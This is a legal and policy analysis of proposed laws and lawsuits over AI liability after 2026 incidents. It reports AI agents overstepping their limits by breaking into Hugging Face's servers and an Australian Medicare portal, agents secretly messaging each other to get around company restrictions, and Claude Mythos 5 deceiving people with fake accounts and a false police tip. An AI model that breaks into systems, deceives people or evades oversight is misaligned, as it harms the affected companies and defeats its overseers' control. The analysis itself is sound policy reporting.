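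Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, has drafted a bill for those cases. Her CLAIM Act, released on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A September draft by Senate negotiators was less demanding on liability. It would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

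Under Trahan's draft, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents had harmed it, which OpenAI has admitted. It would not have to prove that OpenAI should have used its monitors. The same rule would make Anthropic pay for its misconfigured tests, which seems fair because the companies whose systems Claude entered had done nothing to invite it. Making a careful company pay for harm is much easier to justify than convicting it of a crime, so Congress can set a stricter standard in civil law than in criminal law.

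The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, makes a practical case for strict liability in a summary of its model bill. It argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety decisions. It also says that developers use their contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can't test or fix the model. Victims can obtain internal documents once a lawsuit is under way, but they first need enough evidence to persuade a judge to let the case proceed. The institute's bill would apply strict liability only to catastrophic harm, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

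A civil suit needs a victim willing to bring it. Hugging Face has shown little interest, and many companies would rather keep a powerful AI developer as a partner than recover clean-up costs. Damages for an incident of this size would also be small compared with the money at stake in building better models, and the company would pay them, not the executive who approved the test. The best argument for adding a criminal offence is that prosecutors can act without the victim's support. The Hawley–Murphy bill also gives powers to state attorneys general, who could act if the Justice Department would not. Congress often lets them bring civil suits under federal law, but letting them prosecute federal crimes would be very unusual, so the provision probably refers to civil suits.

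### The "morally binding" accord

On 29 September, the day before the hearing, Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, met AI executives privately at the White House. Several heads of leading AI companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump called "morally binding". Roll Call reports that it commits the signatories to the principle that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that earns public trust, and that it sets out "layers of controls and audits" for them to adopt. LaCasse describes the commitment as a voluntary testing regime.

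No one can go to prison for breaking a moral commitment, but the accord could still have some legal effect, especially where it is specific enough to check. If a company promised the public to audit its agents and then didn't, the Federal Trade Commission could call the promise deceptive. A plaintiff could cite the accord as evidence of the precautions that leading developers considered reasonable. A prosecutor could do the same under the Hawley–Murphy bill, whose developer offence depends on what safeguards are reasonable.

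Hawley complained that executives who admit their products are out of control then deny responsibility and ask for an exemption from antitrust law, the rules against agreements between competitors. Such an exemption might let companies agree on safety limits without risking a collusion lawsuit. It would not remove their liability for a break-in, but Hawley rejected both the exemption and the idea that the companies should write their own regulations.

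On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip Claude sent to the police, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and repair any harm. The force said it would not tolerate delayed notification or "a failure to take responsibility". The warning creates no offence, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know the government expected prompt reports.

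### The bill's prospects in December 2026

By early December, there was no sign that a committee had taken up the AI Agent Accountability Act or that either chamber had voted on it. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Hawley and Murphy both hold seats until 2031 and could reintroduce it.

Hawley has had some success with criminal penalties for AI companies before. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved his GUARD Act, which would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. But protecting Hugging Face's servers may attract fewer votes than protecting children, and a bill approved in committee is still far from becoming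 law. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, so the liability bill has to compete for time with Hawley's other proposals.

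## State attorneys general in Florida and California

Dean Baker wanted state prosecutors to prosecute AI executives because he didn't expect the federal government to act. Two attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI when his column appeared. James Uthmeier, a Florida Republican, had opened a criminal investigation of the company in April and was asking for a new criminal law. Rob Bonta, a California Democrat, was investigating the Hugging Face breach and sued over it in November. But Uthmeier is mostly concerned with chatbots and Bonta's case is civil, so neither has yet done what Baker wanted.

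### Florida's proposed crime

At a press conference in Tampa on 8 September, Uthmeier promised to propose "criminal sanctions for these companies when their chatbots break the law", according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. His office issued a press release, but nobody had drafted a bill yet, according to Perry's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) pointed out that the office also didn't specify what a company would have to know or intend. That is the most important term in a criminal law, and without it, it is impossible to say with confidence who could be convicted.

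The proposal is clearer about which companies it covers. It would apply to any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime, including any business with "practical control" over the system's design, training, deployment and safety settings. The word "practical" presumably means a court would look at who actually makes the decisions, whatever the contracts say, so a developer couldn't avoid liability by putting a model's ownership in a separate company.

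CBS News lists design, training, deployment "and" safety settings in the test for practical control, while The Capitolist has "or". If a company must control all four, the test covers developers such as OpenAI and almost nobody else. If one is enough, it also covers an operator that rents a model and chooses its settings. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had designed and trained the model, but the institute had deployed it and decided to run it without cyber safeguards. With "or", both would have had practical control.

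The word "distributes" could extend liability even further. Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, distributes models that other people have built, so on a literal reading it could be criminally liable for what those models do. Uthmeier surely doesn't intend this, and the drafters could exclude it with a sentence.

Practical control also establishes only who the defendant is, not that the defendant did anything wrong, because even careful developers control the training of their own models. The bill would need a separate element of fault, and the press accounts suggest different standards. CBS News writes of products that "aid or abet" crimes. If that phrase has its usual legal meaning, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone at the company wanted the crime to succeed, and there would be hardly any convictions. The Capitolist writes of systems that "participated" in criminal activity.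 If participation by the software is enough, it is a strict liability offence.

The penalties on Uthmeier's list are heavy fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and possibly a suspension of the company's business in Florida. Suspension is the most threatening for a company as rich as OpenAI, and it is technically possible. Some companies have already blocked access from whole states in response to laws on social media and pornography, according to Axios' *Inside Florida's push to regulate AI* (2026). But a suspension would not affect an experimental agent in a Californian test environment. A monitor with the power to inspect a company's tests would be more useful against such an agent.

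All of these penalties fall on companies. Perry reports that Uthmeier acknowledged that "you can't lock up a company behind bars" and then said his office was looking at the executives. He wanted to know how they had designed the products, what they had intended, how aware they were of the crimes and how involved they had been. Those are the right questions to ask before charging a person, but they concern his existing investigation. Nothing he announced on 8 September would create a prison sentence for an executive.

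### A chatbot that helps a gunman and an agent that acts unprompted

The investigation concerns the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman. According to Perry, Ikner asked in the hours and minutes before the attack when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to get media attention. Uthmeier later expanded the investigation to include the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students, because the suspect in that case had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours would hear a gunshot.

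Florida's legal theory is complicity. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the Florida Attorney General's Office cites the state's rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be a principal, and so as guilty as the person who carried it out. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder".

Answering the questions described so far probably wouldn't make a person guilty of murder in Florida, because the state's standard jury instruction requires that a principal consciously intended the crime to happen. A university porter who told Ikner when the student union was busiest would not be guilty, and one who had grown suspicious and answered anyway would be guilty only if he wanted the shooting to take place. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI had that intent, and nobody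 has suggested that any employee did.

Manslaughter by culpable negligence is a more realistic charge. In Florida it carries up to 15 years in prison, and it covers gross and flagrant carelessness by someone who should have known that death or serious injury was likely. Other people can sometimes be convicted of such a charge even though the gunman himself decided to kill. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their son killed four students at his school. But the Crumbleys had given the boy access to the gun and had ignored warnings about him specifically. Uthmeier says OpenAI should have alerted the police because of Ikner's questions. To convict an individual employee, a prosecutor would need to show that the employee saw those questions or knew that the system for catching them was grossly inadequate.

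The summer's break-ins differ from cases in which a chatbot helps a gunman, because no human criminal was involved. In the gunman cases, a person committed murder, and the dispute is about whether the company shares the guilt. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems for the sake of their own test and helped nobody commit a crime, so a law against aiding and abetting would not apply.

Press accounts of Florida's proposal don't clearly separate chatbots that help people commit crimes from chatbots that commit crimes themselves. WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* (2026) describes penalties for both. Since software can't be guilty of a crime, a bill that punished companies whose AI "commits" an offence might cover no cases. The drafters could avoid this by referring to conduct that would be criminal if a human did it intentionally. It would also help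 to write two offences, because the precautions are so different. A chatbot company has to decide which questions to refuse and when to call the police, which takes away some of its users' privacy. A company testing a hacking agent has to keep it off the internet and watch what it does, which doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy.

A simpler reason to doubt that the proposal would have covered the Hugging Face breach is that the model involved was not available to Florida users. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* mentions making the system available to them as part of the test. ChatGPT meets that condition, but the model OpenAI was testing in July was a research model that it never meant to release.

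### Bonta's subpoena and lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on the 30th, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the office wanted more detail about the models' security and the risks they pose. Bonta's remark that negligent developers "can and should be held legally accountable" appeared among the calls for jail, although he had not mentioned jail.

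Six weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business, and OpenAI Group, the business itself, but no executives. It also lists "Does 1–100", a standard device in California that lets a plaintiff add defendants after learning who they are. Bonta could use it to add Altman or a head of research, but the claim against them would still be civil.

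The suit relies on two old areas of law, public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law. Public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people, and it allows a judge to order the defendant to stop and to remedy the harm. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. In the complaint, the state seeks civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which go to the government and not to victims, although Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, writes that it wants damages. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted each of those as one violation, the maximum penalty would be little more than $200,000. Counting misleading statements to the public could produce far more.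 In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $300 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated by counting its misleading communications about pelvic implants.

Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled people looks like the strongest part of the case. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. But OpenAI admitted in its technical report that its monitors were not running on the hacking tests. The claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" is harder to assess. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, but staff had seen enough in May and June to expect some kind of trouble.

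Bonta's complaint falls well short of a criminal charge. It alleges that before the breach OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is close to recklessness, while missing one is at most negligence. A civil plaintiff doesn't have to choose between the two, but a prosecutor charging a crime of recklessness would have to prove that somebody saw the sign and understood it.

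OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. He has a point, because Anthropic is also headquartered in San Francisco and its models broke into real companies too. But Anthropic's staff had no warning like the server takeover of 5 July, which is a good reason to start with OpenAI.

Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling. By his account, it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The lawsuit lets him ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce internal messages, and his lawyers can question executives under oath. An executive may refuse to answer questions if the answers could be incriminating, but a company has no such right and would have to hand over its emails. Any emails showing that Altman was told about the May and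 June warnings would matter more to a criminal case than to this one. The dates of the 80 losses of control would too, because the ones before July could show what OpenAI had learned and who had learned it.

Other states have also used civil tools. The early August letter about the breach came from a coalition of 15 states (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). It asked OpenAI for records, including those of any earlier intrusions. Alabama's consumer protection subpoena followed on 24 August (Gold, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta's 2025 letters to congressional leaders opposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws and did not address punishing companies. The Senate struck out the ban that July by 99 votes to 1.

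### State crimes that might apply

District attorneys could also fulfil Baker's hope. In California, they are elected and bring most criminal cases, and San Francisco's could charge OpenAI without asking Bonta. Any of these prosecutors would have to find an offence that fits. The table lists the most plausible ones in the two states, with the maximum sentence for the basic form of each.

| Offence | Required state of mind | Longest sentence | Problem in the July cases |
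| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer hacking (California) | Knowing access, or knowingly causing it, without permission | 3 years | Staff did not know of the access |
| Computer hacking (Florida) | Wilful and knowing | 5 years | The same, and no clear link to Florida |
| Hiding a serious danger (California) | Actual knowledge | 3 years | Nobody was in physical danger |
| Manslaughter by culpable negligence (Florida) | Gross carelessness | 15 years | Nobody died |
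| Public nuisance (California) | Usually at least criminal negligence | 6 months | Few people affected so far |
| False advertising (California) | Knew or should have known the claim was misleading | 6 months | Punishes the claim and not the break-in |

Florida passed the first state computer crime law in 1978, and every state now has one. Like the federal hacking law, most of these laws punish only people who meant to get in or at least knew what they were doing, so moving the case from federal to state court gains very little.

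California's law on hidden dangers is closer to what Baker wants, since it was written with managers in mind. A manager who actually knows that a product or business practice carries a serious concealed danger must promptly report it to the state's workplace safety agency and warn the employees affected. A manager who knowingly fails to do so can go to prison. But the danger must be one of death or grave injury and fall under some agency's regulatory authority, so stolen credentials and copied code don't qualify. An executive who knew that an agent could get into a hospital's systems and kept quiet would be at greater legal risk, if a prosecutor could identify an agency with authority over the danger.

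Of the offences on the list, false advertising comes closest to fitting the published facts. It applies to individuals as well as companies, and a prosecutor doesn't need to prove that the speaker knew the claim was misleading if reasonable care would have revealed it. If an executive had tried to sell a product by telling customers that OpenAI monitored all its dangerous tests, that could be a crime on Bonta's version of events. The sentence would be six months at most, and a first offender might well get a fine. It would be an odd result, because the conviction would be for a sales claim and not for the agents' break-ins at several companies that summer.

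Public nuisance is a crime in California as well as a ground for a lawsuit, so Bonta could in principle have prosecuted OpenAI for much the same conduct he is now suing over. He would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company had interfered with a considerable number of people, most of whom have so far only been put at risk. In the civil case he has less to prove and can get an order that changes how OpenAI tests its models.

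A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The legislature specifically considered loss of control when it passed the law, and it chose civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation rather than jail time.

### Jurisdiction and extradition

A state can generally prosecute a crime only if some part of it, or its result, happened there. California has the best claim to jurisdiction over the July breach because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. A state where Hugging Face suffered the damage would also have a claim. Florida would need to find a victim or an affected computer within its borders, which is much harder for the breach than for a shooting in Tallahassee.

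Even with jurisdiction, Florida might not be able to get custody of the defendant. The Constitution requires a state to return someone who commits a crime elsewhere and flees, but an executive who was working in San Francisco at the time has not fled from Florida. California's extradition statute allows, but does not require, the governor to surrender such a person. It also refers to acts "intentionally resulting in a crime" in the other state, which hardly describes a failure to switch on a monitor. Governors sometimes refuse such requests, as New York's did in 2025 when Louisiana sought a doctor whom prosecutors there had charged over abortion pills. An executive under indictment in Florida could probably stay free by remaining in California, though business travel would be difficult.

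Uthmeier can pursue Altman more easily in civil court. On 1 June he sued OpenAI and Altman under Florida's consumer protection law. His office published the complaint, which seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct. This is the closest any state has come to punishing an AI executive as an individual. The suit concerns the marketing and safety of ChatGPT, not rogue agents, and if Altman lost, he would have to pay money or obey a court order.

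### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict or where Congress has decided to take over a field. The federal hacking law leaves the states' own hacking laws in place. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 calling for AI regulation to be exclusively federal, and a Florida bill on chatbots and children soon conflicted with it, according to Axios. The order set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't override those laws by itself, because only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can do that.

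Congress may still override state AI laws. The draft that Senate negotiators produced in September would have done so, and Barmann reports that a comprehensive federal bill was still pending in November with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The effect would depend on the wording, but bills of this kind often spare laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud, nuisance and manslaughter. Florida's proposed offence would apply only to AI companies, so a federal law would be much more likely to override it than the old statutes Bonta chose.

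Florida has two further problems with chatbots that it would not have with hacking agents, such as those that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post, and it limits state criminal law as well as lawsuits. It probably doesn't protect a company whose own model wrote the words, but courts have not settled the question. The company could also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, but did not rule it out for good. *Mind the Gap*, a University of Miami Law Review article on the Florida children's bill, also treats compelled speech and the liability of intermediaries as unresolved.

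### Both matters in December 2026

By early December, no Florida legislator appeared to have filed Uthmeier's proposal as a bill. The next regular session begins in March 2027, and nothing can pass before then unless the state calls a special session, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Florida lawmakers are willing to create crimes involving AI. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis signed an act that made it a second-degree felony to create child sexual abuse material with AI. But that act punishes the person who makes the images, and a law against the company that built the tool would face much better funded opposition. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI had produced no publicly known charge eight months after it began.

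On 5 December, California's lawsuit was less than three weeks old, and it was too early for a court to have ruled on whether losing control of an AI agent can be a public nuisance. Bonta wrote in his 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" and that he had sued to hold it accountable, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He had announced no criminal case against the company or anyone who works there.

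## The Sanders–Casar bill: prison for building superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to permanently ban AI systems that outdo humans at most mental work. Under their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, anyone who tried to build one could get up to 20 years in prison. Most of the other demands start from something an AI agent has done, but under this bill a prosecutor would not have to prove that the system had broken into anything.

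### Two dates in September

Sanders called for a pause in AI development in August, in a letter that cited the rogue models, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). He and Casar announced the bill on 3 September. The press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming legislation". They published a summary that day but not the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) nevertheless reported that Sanders had introduced the bill.

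The bill's text came out on 23 September, the day the two lawmakers introduced it, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The bill still had no number that afternoon, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The dates matter because the definition of superintelligence changed between them.

### The ban, the pause and the new department

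The permanent ban covers both developing and deploying superintelligence. The temporary pause would cover "advanced AI", which the sponsors define as any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, as Stan reports. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about a month. GPT-4 probably crossed the threshold in 2023, and the research group Epoch AI had counted about 30 such models by the middle of 2025. The pause would therefore stop work on new flagship models at every leading American developer.

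The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, as could the Senate by refusing to confirm its head.

Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor the most advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, oversee the removal of those it found, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on agreements for a worldwide ban.

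According to Sanders and Casar's September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would punish anyone who tried to break or get round the ban or the pause. That could include engineers and investors as well as executives. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the 20-year term would apply "in some cases", so lesser violations may carry lighter penalties. It isn't clear whether someone who built an ordinary model without a charter after the pause ended would risk the full term.

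Companies would face "the corporate death penalty". The phrase usually means dissolving a company, which is normally done by the state that incorporated it. Federal criminal law has no punishment by that name, though the sentencing guidelines tell judges to fine an organisation everything it owns if it operated primarily for a criminal purpose. The charter would give the federal government a simpler method, because a company that lost it could no longer legally build or sell advanced AI. Under the summary's wording, a single attempt to get round the pause could be enough to trigger the penalty.

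### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The sponsors describe 20 years as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but they name no statute. TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* both repeated the comparison. It is only partly right. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years and up to life. The 20-year maximum matches the separate offence of helping a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear weapons programme. The bill is therefore much milder than the law against building a bomb, and the sponsors mention no minimum sentence.

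The bill's structure is closer to that of nuclear law. Building an atomic bomb is a crime even if the bomb is never used. Similarly, a prosecutor under the Sanders–Casar bill could act before anyone got hurt and would not have to attribute an agent's act to a human, because training a large model is itself a deliberate human act. Someone has to approve the budget and reserve the chips, and because the cost is so high, that person is often at the top of the company. The chief executive would therefore be a more likely defendant under this bill than in cases over the July break-ins, where the likely defendants are on-call staff and engineers.

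Under the bill, prosecutors would also not have to prove the disputed forecast that Krueger's endangerment theory depends on. Congress would already have judged the danger, so the jury would only have to decide whether the defendant had built what the bill bans.

It is usually easy to tell whether someone is building a nuclear weapon. The Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and is mainly intended as a weapon or for developing one. A physicist working on such a device knows what it is for. The work also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. But a superintelligence would be made from the same chips and much the same data as a customer service assistant, and its developer would mostly learn what it could do by testing it after training.

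### Whether a present-day model is already superintelligent

The sponsors' 3 September summary defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan, the 23 September text defines it as a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the later version adds humanity's destruction.

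Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor would have a strong case that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the summer's incidents, is banned. It is better than most people at programming, mathematics and many other subjects, which is surely a broad range.

The later wording is narrower, but whether the model meets it depends on choices that the definition leaves open. The model probably does better than an average adult at most tasks done on a computer, but the claim that it does better than the best specialist in each field is much weaker. The count also depends on how finely someone divides up human work. A list with separate entries for tax law, contract law and patent law gives a different result for the same model than a list with one entry for law. At a trial, each side could find a respectable expert to defend the list that it prefers.

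The test for disempowering humanity is more reassuring, because breaking into a few companies comes nowhere near meeting it. But it is no easier to apply. There is no accepted way to measure how close a system is to meeting it, and a developer can't safely find out by letting the system try.

Casar gave a third definition of superintelligence, AI that humans can no longer control or turn off, in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. This is closer to what worries most people, but being hard to control is different from being highly intelligent. A very capable system in a well-guarded data centre might be easy to switch off, while a crude computer virus that has spread to a million machines might be impossible to stop.

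The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Mythos 5 showed that it can deceive humans when it set up fake accounts to press a software maintainer during the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. GPT-4 showed the same capacity in a 2023 test, when it told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment to get help with a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Many coding agents can edit their own instructions, which arguably counts as modifying their own functions.

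Accounts differ on what would happen to systems with these characteristics. Roll Call describes a ban, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The sponsors' own documents of 3 September also conflict. The press release lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands as grounds for a ban, but in the summary the department would have that ability removed. A loose list would do little damage if the characteristics only triggered an inspection, but if they triggered a ban backed by prison, the law would cover practically every leading model now on sale.

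Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has the banned traits. The objection is correct on the broader reading. The sponsors' press release provides some of the evidence by quoting messages that OpenAI's agents secretly exchanged while getting around the company's restrictions. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology. That suggests he doesn't intend the broader reading. If so, the sponsors should rule it out in the bill's text.

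### How courts might handle the definition

The Constitution doesn't allow a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law because it made judges estimate the risk posed by an imagined typical version of a crime. A defendant charged with building superintelligence would argue that the phrase "most domains or tasks" requires a similar guess.

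Courts might save the law by requiring proof of what the defendant knew. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that a man was not guilty of having an unregistered machine gun unless he knew his rifle could fire automatically. A judge who followed that case would require prosecutors to prove that an executive knew the model was better than humans at most tasks. That would be fair to the executive, but it would again reward companies that test their models less.

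An attempt might be easier to prove than the completed crime, because the prosecutor would rely on the company's aim rather than its results. Several companies have stated that aim publicly. Meta, for example, named its AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025. If a company announced that it was building superintelligence and then bought the chips, prosecutors would already have much of their evidence. Companies would probably remove the word from their websites soon after the bill passed, but their old emails would remain.

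The pause is much easier to enforce than the ban because it sets a numerical limit on the operations in a training run. Investigators could work out that number from how many chips were used, their speed and the hours they ran. Like the alcohol limit for drivers, the limit catches some people who are doing nothing dangerous. It also misses some who are, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing. Developers could still tell in advance whether a planned run would exceed the limit, and a law with a 20-year sentence should offer at least that.

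The licensing system could do something similar for the ban. If the department approved a plan and the model turned out more capable than expected, the developer could argue that it had relied on an official's assurance, which American courts sometimes accept as a defence. The sponsors could go further and define the crime as building a large system without approval, or continuing after the department had ordered a halt, so that nobody would have to guess what a jury would consider superintelligence.

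Vague definitions matter less when the penalty is lighter, as in Josh Hawley's 2025 bill on testing advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill concerns systems that can work on their own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. It uses these terms mainly to identify systems for the government to assess, so a developer who unintentionally builds a system that fits them faces an assessment rather than prison.

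### The summer's break-ins under the bill

Sanders and Casar relied heavily on the rogue agent incidents. Their press release cites the admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had hacked other companies, and adds that the systems were "violating the law". It also cites the companies' promises, such as OpenAI's that it would "halt further development" if a system outgrew its safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to make them keep those promises. The companies promised to stop unless they had adequate safeguards, but the bill goes further, and its ban would apply even to a developer that could show its system was safe.

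The bill would not make the break-ins themselves a crime. OpenAI would be guilty over the events of July only if the models it was testing counted as superintelligence or had a banned precursor characteristic, or if the pause was in force. The entry into Hugging Face's servers would be evidence of what the models could do.

A pause in force since early 2026 might well have prevented the breach, because OpenAI could not lawfully have continued developing its research model. That counts in the bill's favour, although it would have meant stopping nearly all the work. Once the pause ended, a company with a charter could leave its monitors off during a hacking test without committing the crime of building superintelligence. The department could presumably forbid that in its rules, but the Hawley–Murphy bill deals with it directly. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could also break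 into a hospital's systems, and the pause would not cover its developer.

In October, Sanders called for the prosecution of chief executives "when their products break the law". His own bill would not do that.

### Supporters, objections and status

The bill has some support inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called the ban a positive change for the foreseeable future. Their support gives some weight to the sponsors' warnings, but it doesn't help define superintelligence.

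Some people who share the sponsors' fears have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with pushing Congress to act but wanted "a more measured approach". USA Today, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the bill the most extreme AI legislation to date.

The main political objection is that American prison sentences would not stop developers in China. President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that the United States and China could do something similar now. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because both sides gave up missiles under the 1987 treaty, whereas the bill would stop American developers at once and leave the agreement for later. Casar acknowledged that some in the industry oppose a mandatory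 pause without an international deal. He replied that letting companies set their own limits "is not how this works in any other industry", which is a good argument for regulation but doesn't address what China would do in the meantime. The bill's call for export controls is a better answer, because they could slow Chinese developers by denying them chips.

A similar bill is before the British Parliament. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

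The American bill's prospects are not much better. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. By early December, Sanders and Casar were its only known sponsors, and there was no sign of a hearing or a vote. It too will lapse on 3 January 2027, but Sanders's term runs until 2031, so he could introduce it again.

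## Australia: an OpenAI agent and a government health site

About three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and told the government in September. Australian prosecutors can prove a company's guilt in a way that American federal prosecutors can't, and the government is considering a new crime for developers that fail to control their models. By early December, nobody had been charged.

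### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research task on medical spending. The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of the public ones. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November, says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that the agency Services Australia runs and that researchers mostly use for aggregate figures. This was between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California, which probably explains why reports give both dates.

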